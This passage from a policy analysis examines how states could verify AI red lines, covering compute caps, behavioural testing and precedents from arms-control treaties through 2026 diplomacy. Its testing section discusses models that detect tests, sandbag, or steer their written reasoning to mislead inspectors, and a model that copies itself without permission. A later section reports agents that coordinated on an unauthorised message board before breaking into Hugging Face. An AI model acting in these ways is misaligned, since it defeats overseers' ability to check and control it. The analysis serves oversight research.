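Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, and each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The smallest prohibited run would take one chip 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds. To finish it in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need about 32,000 chips.

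Hiding that many chips would be hard. They equal about 2% of the H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024. If a register listed 2 million chips and a state had diverted 32,000 of them, inspectors who checked 190 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

If better methods cut the computation needed tenfold, 3,200 chips would be enough. Inspectors would have to check about 1,900 chips for the same chance of detecting the run. A state might not need a secret site, because 3,200 chips are only a tenth of a legitimate data centre with 32,000, and power meters with a 10% margin of error could miss them. The run would also use only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so it would be legal unless the parties had lowered the limit. After a second tenfold gain, 320 chips would be enough, but the RAND methods are for projects that use thousands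 of chips for months.

The timing of a tenfold gain in training efficiency is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or tenfold roughly every three and a half years. However, their largest experiments used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, one ten-millionth as many as the forbidden run, and frontier models may have improved at a different rate.

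Progress seems to have accelerated since then. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI published its loss figures for 13 models in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the non-profit evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

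The number of chips needed is not necessarily falling seven times faster, because developers can also reduce loss by using more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, the recent pace may not last. But even the slower rate that Patel and Han measured would badly weaken a fixed limit during the years a treaty can take to negotiate and ratify.

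Some developers would rather limit a model's loss, which reflects what it has learned, than the number of operations used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Laboratories would agree on a level and not train models past it until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. This stage can have a large effect on capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone could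 therefore push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

Another response is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a restriction. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both. Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted work in the same field, and the paper does not define that boundary.

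Openly released models are a more basic problem, because a person who downloads one needs no training run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best closed model only 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Chip registers would probably not cover consumer chips, and monitoring everyone who owns such a chip would require surveillance that few people would accept.

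Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot indefinitely prevent access to a given AI capability. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand a new danger and prepare defences before it spreads. They suggest that states could gain more time by also limiting chip manufacturing.

States also need time to respond when they detect a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI while their supply of compute keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with the frontier, and the less time the other has to react. In Gan's calculations, verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that cheaper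 monitoring could matter as much as better monitoring.

### Testing how a model behaves

Inspectors would have to test the model itself to verify compliance with most red lines on behaviour, because a count of computing operations does not show whether a model will resist being switched off or help someone make a biological weapon.

Inspectors would first need to know that the model being tested is the one the company uses. Confidential computing could help by producing a digital fingerprint of each model's weights and code for inspectors to compare. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that researchers had nearly solved this in theory and would need one to four years to make it work in practice. They were much less confident that the tests themselves would measure the right thing. Testers may lack the time or skill to draw out everything a model can do, and a dishonest developer could train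 the model to do badly on the tests.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to find. Suppose a model tries to copy itself without permission once in every 100,000 tasks. Inspectors who ran 1,000 realistic tests would have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, it would try about 100 times a day.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR's *Notes* summarises a November 2026 study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A good result is weaker evidence if the model could tell what the test was for, though this finding does not prove that models behave worse outside tests.

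Inspectors could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In April 2026 METR reported that a little extra training raised four models' average success at controlling how they wrote this reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on unfamiliar tasks. Success was still rare, so the reasoning remained useful evidence. But a government determined to mislead inspectors could train a model much harder to do so.

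Even a cooperative company has trouble showing that its models are safe. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. On 20 October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

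In the same review, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Foreign inspectors would probably see less than METR did and would have to allow for a government trying to deceive them.

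### Which red lines are easiest to check

A cap on the size of training runs is the easiest limit on frontier AI to verify, at least while a forbidden run needs tens of thousands of chips. A rule that developers must keep a model's weights inside a secure data centre is also fairly practical to verify, since inspectors can watch the doors and limit how much data leaves the building. Anyone could check compliance with a ban on releasing models that help people make weapons by testing models once they are public. But those tests would miss models that a government or company used only in-house, and they would come too late for an open model, which people could already have downloaded.

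Inspectors need much less technology to detect social scoring, because a government cannot easily score millions of people without their noticing. Journalists and former officials can reveal the details. Secret surveillance is harder to detect, and both practices may need too few chips to attract inspectors' attention.

Red lines on military use are difficult to verify, even when clearly worded. A drone that waits for a soldier's approval can look the same as one that does not, and its owner may be able to switch between the two with a software update. Baker and colleagues note that small AI systems are often enough for narrow military tasks, so counting chips would not help much. Nuclear-armed states are also unlikely to let foreign inspectors study their launch software. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons may still be worth agreeing on without inspections, since a state would gain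 so little by breaking it.

The hardest limits to check are those on AI that improves itself and on how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being tested. A laboratory can do forbidden research on declared chips, with a small staff, alongside work that the treaty allows. If a rule required a person to understand and approve each important change, inspectors could find the signed approval in the records, but they would have to question the signer to learn whether anyone had understood the change.

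## What earlier bans on dangerous technologies show

In 1972, states agreed to ban biological weapons even though they had no way to inspect each other's laboratories. Supporters of AI red lines take hope from cases like this. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists seven treaties and one declaration as evidence that governments can agree, and claims that humanity has "consistently come together" when inaction would have been catastrophic.

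"Consistently" is too strong, because the list includes only attempts that produced an agreement. It omits the failed 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control. The declaration on human cloning is not binding, and the high seas treaty is mainly about conservation. The other six treaties are better tests. The most important questions for a global limit on AI are whether the states best able to break each ban accepted it, and what they gave up by doing so.

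| Treaty and timing | Did the states most able to break it join? | What did those states give up? | Did they have a substitute? | How can others check? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (talks 1965, text 1968, in force 1970) | Most did; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left | Five nuclear powers gave up very little; the others gave up the right to a bomb | Protection by allies; civil nuclear power | International inspectors | Nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than many people feared |
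| Biological Weapons Convention (talks 1969, text 1972, in force 1975) | Nearly all | A weapon that American planners thought unreliable | Nuclear weapons | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (talks 1980, text 1993, in force 1997) | Nearly all; Egypt, Israel and North Korea are outside | Large stockpiles | Other weapons | Inspectors at military sites and chemical plants | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but a few attacks continued |
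| Montreal Protocol (talks 1986, text 1987, in force 1989) | Yes, eventually every UN member | Profitable chemicals | Yes, within a few years | States' reports; scientists can sample the air | Use of the listed chemicals fell by about 99% |
| Mine Ban Treaty (talks 1996, text 1997, in force 1999) | No: China, Russia and the United States are outside | Nothing | Other weapons | States' own reports | Members destroyed over 55 million mines; five members left |
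| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (talks and text 2017, in force 2021) | No nuclear-armed state joined | Nothing | None that they accept | Inspectors in member states, none of which has the weapons | No state has dismantled a warhead under it |

The great powers joined the first four treaties, none of which required them to give up anything they openly regarded as essential. They stayed out of the last two, which would have banned weapons they still wanted.

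### Bargains the great powers accepted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promised not to pass the weapons on and to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to admit inspectors. In return, those members could get help with civil nuclear power.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with a central role in preventing this, though the cost of a bomb and the protection of powerful allies must also have helped. But Iraq, a treaty member, hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

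The five nuclear powers have done much less about their side of the bargain. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference became the third in a row to end without agreement, which its president called "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the war in Iran and the five powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. NTI's *Three Strikes* adds that China is rapidly expanding its arsenal and that the last arms control agreement between the United States and Russia has expired.

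The United States and China might well accept an AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would protect their lead. Other countries would probably remember that the nuclear powers promised in that 1968 treaty to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for a ban that treats its members equally. The United States and Russia had by far the largest stockpiles, and both destroyed what they had declared, Russia by 2017 and the United States by 2023. The Global Call puts the total destroyed by all members at more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors visit private chemical plants. Much of the chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because it restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

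The Chemical Weapons Convention banned weapons that had limited military value against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and the United States and Russia kept their nuclear weapons. The treaty still took about 17 years from the start of serious talks to enter into force. Destroying declared stockpiles also leaves any that a member hides. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later held its forces responsible for further chemical attacks. A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand an inspection at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first quarter-century.

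The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was the most successful of the six. It shows that governments can act on a scientific warning before most of the harm occurs. Scientists predicted the damage in 1974 and reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before the agreement.

However, conditions were unusually good. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more from avoided skin cancers than it would lose. In the race model, this is the case where *d* is above 2 and a state would hold back even if no other state did. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the change and a fund to pay for it, and members stopped trading in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

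Detection was easy too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Detecting them required no factory inspections because the gas spreads through air that anyone can sample, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

A two-thirds majority of the protocol's members can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change binds every member, including those that voted against it. The US Senate approved this in 1988 by 83 votes to none. This weakens a common objection to flexible AI rules, because the United States accepted an international body that can tighten limits without its consent. However, it knew which chemicals the limits covered and expected to benefit.

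### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons, and that they might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It provided for no inspectors, and a member that suspected another of cheating could only ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

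The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially developed medicines and vaccines, to do much of the secret work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built factories that could produce tonnes of anthrax in a war.

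In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but could not visit it, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

The proof came from a defector, an official admission and a field investigation. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then went to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

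A Soviet programme with tens of thousands of staff stayed largely hidden for about fifteen years. This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers, although the staff had no safe way to report a violation and risked severe punishment. A forbidden AI project could also be much smaller.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had ended their biological weapons program. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they may have cheated partly because they assumed that everyone did. Baker and colleagues suspect that even an extreme danger might lead rivals to cooperate only if they can check on each other. The biological weapons ban suggests that rivals may sign a ban even when they can't check on each other, but that one of them may then break it.

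The Soviet case also weakens the argument that inspections matter less when a state would gain little by cheating. American planners thought germ weapons were hardly worth having, but Soviet planners evidently disagreed. A government that sees little value in a banned technology cannot safely assume that its rival sees it the same way.

Members tried to repair the treaty by starting talks on an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. People now raise both objections to AI inspections. By August 2026, a new working group had spent 50 working days on ways to strengthen the treaty, according to CBW Events (2026), which reports on the talks. Delegates had largely settled the text, but CBW Events warned that five days was a tight schedule for the last session, which was to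 begin on 7 December. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, finds that the norm against biological weapons is strong but that states have struggled to build effective institutions around it.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, wanted central control over atomic technology. It had already joined Britain and Canada in proposing a UN commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. The Soviet Union had agreed in December 1945, on condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters.

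A group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then designed an Atomic Development Authority. It would have had a worldwide monopoly over the materials, plants and processes needed to make bombs, and would also have developed atomic energy for peaceful purposes. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the designers wanted it to have more than a policing role because they thought a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

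President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Its designers had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations and wanted a simple majority to decide on it, with no veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only in stages, as the controls took effect.

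Baruch announced the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons, and only then discuss how to make sure everyone complied. He also refused any limit on the veto.

Each side had proposed the order that suited it. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its only counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

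The Soviet position on inspection did change, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files to show how. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet case looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

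A Soviet diplomat was more candid in private, telling one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to follow its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

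A less centralised plan might not have done better. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans disagreed among themselves about the veto, but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. The disputes over inspection, the veto and the order of disarmament were real, but they may also have given both governments a respectable reason to reject an agreement neither wanted.

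Michael Kratsios's objections to international control of AI are much closer to the Soviet position of 1946 than to the American one. China's situation also resembles the Soviet Union's in that mutual restraint would halt its progress while it was behind. Negotiators would again have to decide whether inspections or restraint came first, and whether a great power could veto its own punishment.

The Global Call's proposed treaty is far less centralised than the authority Baruch proposed in 1946, which would have run the dangerous industry itself rather than audit it. The failure of Baruch's plan is therefore strong evidence against an international monopoly on frontier AI, but weaker evidence against a ban that states enforce at home. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, completed 22 years later, kept nuclear plants under national control and did not change the Security Council veto. By then both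 superpowers had the bomb and shared an interest in keeping others from getting it.

### Bans the great powers stayed out of

The Mine Ban Treaty shows how quickly willing governments can move. Earlier talks had produced only modest limits on mines, in the same consensus-bound forum where talks on autonomous weapons later stalled. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. At that second meeting, 122 governments signed. The number of countries with mined land has since fallen from 99 to 57. Even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years.

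Russia, which had never joined the treaty, invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines widely. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and Finland and Poland followed that summer, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Ukraine told the UN it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the treaty still binds 162 countries and that researchers found Ukraine using mines too.

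Members had promised "never under any circumstances" to use these weapons, which is close to how the Global Call defines a red line. The five states that left had all joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian attack seemed less likely. Their promise applied whether or not Russia made the same one, and they accepted that until they expected to fight Russia.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has not yet lost members in this way, but its members had no nuclear weapons to give up. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a consensus declaration. Members agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but not on how to fund that help in the long run, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The treaty may add to the stigma against nuclear weapons, but it is a very weak precedent for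 binding the states that matter most.

The human cloning declaration of 2005 is weaker still. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against cloning to produce a baby, a practice hardly any government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research as well, but Britain and other countries that allowed it refused. The UN General Assembly eventually passed a non-binding text by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. An AI treaty that tried to cover all six of the campaign's risk areas could lose its least disputed ban in the same way.

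### What studies of treaties have found

A treaty can have many members and still change very little. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a synthesis that they and their colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2022. The team searched for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries and found 224. They put the results on a common scale and statistically combined those from the 82 higher-quality studies.

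Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly had no measurable effect, and a few seemed to do harm. For example, studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

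Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

These findings are a good reason to doubt that states' signatures alone would make an AI treaty work. They are less informative about any particular ban. "Oversight" often means a committee that reads governments' reports, which is very different from sending inspectors into a chemical plant. Treaties against rare disasters are also hard to study statistically, because nobody can count the nuclear wars a treaty prevented.

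Researchers also disagree about how to separate a treaty's effects from its members' intentions, since states that already plan to comply are more likely to join. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract such states and still constrain them.

The finding on enforcement is awkward for AI, because governments worried about sovereignty dislike strong penalties most. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its members penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty by restricting trade with them, and enforced these restrictions at their own borders, without a world authority.

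### How AI differs

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments built the nuclear and biological arsenals. This is a smaller obstacle to a ban than it might seem, because the chemical weapons ban and the Montreal Protocol both reached private industry through national law. Companies can also be easier to control than armies, since they need customers, investors and legal permission to operate. But under the Montreal Protocol, DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another, while a company whose business depends on having the most capable model has no obvious substitute for it. A ban only on models that help people make weapons would leave companies free to offer similar models without that ability, if developers can reliably remove it.

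Wide commercial use is a bigger difficulty. Chlorine can kill people but also purifies drinking water, so the chemical weapons treaty bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose and permits peaceful uses. A similar approach suits bans on particular uses of AI but is much less suitable for a limit on capability, because the ability that makes a model dangerous may be the one customers pay for.

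AI also changes much faster than the technologies in the table. If training efficiency keeps rising tenfold every three and a half years, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, developers would need about 70,000 times less compute for the same result after the 17 years that the chemical weapons ban took. Over the roughly two years that the Montreal Protocol took, the reduction would be only about fourfold. A fixed limit on compute would therefore have to be achieved about as quickly as the Montreal Protocol was.

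### Which AI prohibitions the record supports

The record is most encouraging for narrow bans on technologies that armed forces can do without. In 1995, governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had used them widely, though a Chinese company had already shown one at arms fairs. China, Russia and the United States eventually joined the ban, and their armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs.

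A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons also could not rely on inspections, and the Soviet germ programme is a reason to be cautious about such bans. But leaders have a personal reason to keep the launch decision for themselves or their officers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for striking back if an attack had killed its leaders. Its designers reportedly considered making it fully automatic, but the version they built left the last step to officers in a bunker.

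Bans on AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons also have a fairly good basis, because nearly every state has already renounced the weapons. According to the Global Call, the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban began listing possible misuses of AI in a March 2026 report. The chemical treaty would be the better model of the two, since it has inspectors and a record of dealing with private companies.

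Autonomous weapons look more like landmines, because a country that fears a stronger neighbour may want them. A majority of states could probably agree on a ban without the main military powers. The 2025 withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that some members would leave if war seemed near.

The precedents offer the least support for a limit on how capable AI may become. No treaty in the table made the leading powers stop developing a technology they considered central to their economic and military strength. The Baruch Plan would have done so, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would go first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did limit a decisive technology, but only by exempting the states that already had it.

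## Agreement among all states, among a coalition, or between the United States and China

Governments can seek a limit on AI through the UN, a coalition of willing countries, or a deal between the United States and China. The Center on International Cooperation saw all three efforts under way during one week of September 2026 and thought they might eventually come together at the UN.

| Route | Whom it could bind | Whom it leaves out | Position in early December 2026 |
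|---|---|---|---|
| UN | States that ratify a treaty, or every member if the Security Council orders it | Nobody in principle, but a treaty would not bind states that stay out | An expert panel, one global dialogue and a call for a framework within a year |
| Coalition | Its own members, and companies that want to sell to them | So far, the United States and China | Political declarations with no prohibition |
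| United States and China | The two states and, through their laws, most frontier developers | The other 191 UN members | A dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, with no prohibition |

### What the UN produced in 2026

At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the Scientific Panel released a preliminary report on AI's risks and opportunities. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions, and stressed an urgent need for guardrails.

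"Guardrails" can mean anything from a safety test to an outright ban. Hickok and colleagues mention no specific prohibition proposed by the panel or the dialogue, though they had reason to, since Rotenberg signed the Global Call. The panel is also unlikely to propose one, because states asked it to assess evidence without prescribing policy.

António Guterres announced four initiatives in Geneva: a pledge on child safety, a network to build countries' AI capacity, a global fund for AI, and a scheme for openness about AI's environmental effects. The child safety pledge overlaps with one of the campaign's six risk areas, but it creates no legal duty.

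The campaign's organisers had hoped that the panel would publish a brief on verifiable red lines and that the dialogue would produce a list of red lines. The panel's September brief was instead about misaligned AI agents. It describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they broke into Hugging Face. Negotiators could use the incident as an example of what a ban on uncontrolled agents should prevent, but states would still have to write the ban.

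Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

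States could do all of this without forbidding anything. For example, they might agree on how to test models and let each government decide what to do about the results. But in the same speech, Guterres also asked for two limits closer to red lines. He said humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he called for urgent talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Three days earlier, the Geneva conference on those weapons had removed the word "negotiate" from its plans.

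Guterres's year runs until November 2027, but he leaves office at the end of 2026. Hickok and colleagues call the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. A Secretary-General can keep a subject on the agenda but cannot make states negotiate, and the US position probably matters more. CSIS judged in 2025 that American opposition had substantially reduced the Global Dialogue's near-term relevance, because global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology. The United States has since voted against the panel's membership, and the committee vote of November 2026 showed that other governments were divided too.

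The UN Security Council can bind governments that never accepted a particular rule, a power that a coalition or a pair of states lacks.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call

Some leaders decided not to wait for the United States. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that they saw the country as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was lifting its share prices and economy. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's, Mark Carney, to ask for support, Carney answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney has also suggested a new international body for "technology stability" to help governments agree on rules and limits.

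On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so support went well beyond the West.

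The signatories asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a much weaker measure than requiring developers to stop, but states would have to define and measure a threshold for either one.

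President Emmanuel Macron of France then gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, for the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as did Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero, and three other civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omitted one of the ten companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, without explanation.

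The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support independent evaluation. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents and to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

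Developers also committed to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This is the closest the Paris Call comes to a behaviour red line. It applies to systems that a laboratory keeps in-house, which the Council of Europe's convention and China's rules on generative AI could both fail to cover. But a developer promises only that it will be able to switch a model off, and it decides when to do so. The commitment also does not cover an escaped copy or a model that others have downloaded, because neither is within the developer's control.

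The developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration" in open models, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and wanted to preserve the benefits of open development. Mistral, which publishes many of its models, could sign this without changing its plans.

The Paris Call therefore prohibits nothing, and as a political declaration it creates no legal duties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, one of the Global Call's organisers, criticised the Paris Call for lacking teeth. The participants did not agree on any limits on risk.

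They do not seem to have agreed immediately even on how to describe their common ground. In the Canadian copy, they agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification", which would be the most important item for a treaty.

The absences are at least as important as the wording. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and no Chinese developer is on either list. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did join the discussion, which suggests that the US government was willing to talk to the coalition, if not to commit itself.

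### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres announced his timetable at the close of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Participants backed an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, but most of their specific requests were about access to AI. The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic level of compute.

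The summit did not produce a ban, according to Xinhua's account. But it did offer poorer countries a reason to join, which the Paris Call mostly lacks. A government that doubts it will ever train a frontier model may care little about a common evaluation framework, but it would gain directly from access to a regional data centre. If the leaders who met in Paris paid for some of what the Bridgetown participants wanted, they could assemble a much larger coalition.

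### Whether a coalition can influence outsiders

A coalition can also influence foreign companies, because they want to sell to its members. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan together have about 680 million people, most of them in rich countries. If they all required the same safeguards, a company might find it cheaper to apply them everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, after the EU rules that foreign companies have adopted worldwide.

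Whether the threat of losing market access makes a company comply depends on how much the rule would cost it. A company that earns a quarter of its revenue in the coalition's countries would probably accept a rule that cost it 5% of its worldwide revenue, since leaving would cost 25%. It would not accept one that let a rival take its lead and cost it half its business. Market access is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons, provided that developers can remove that ability fairly cheaply. It is much less likely to make a company slow its development of frontier models.

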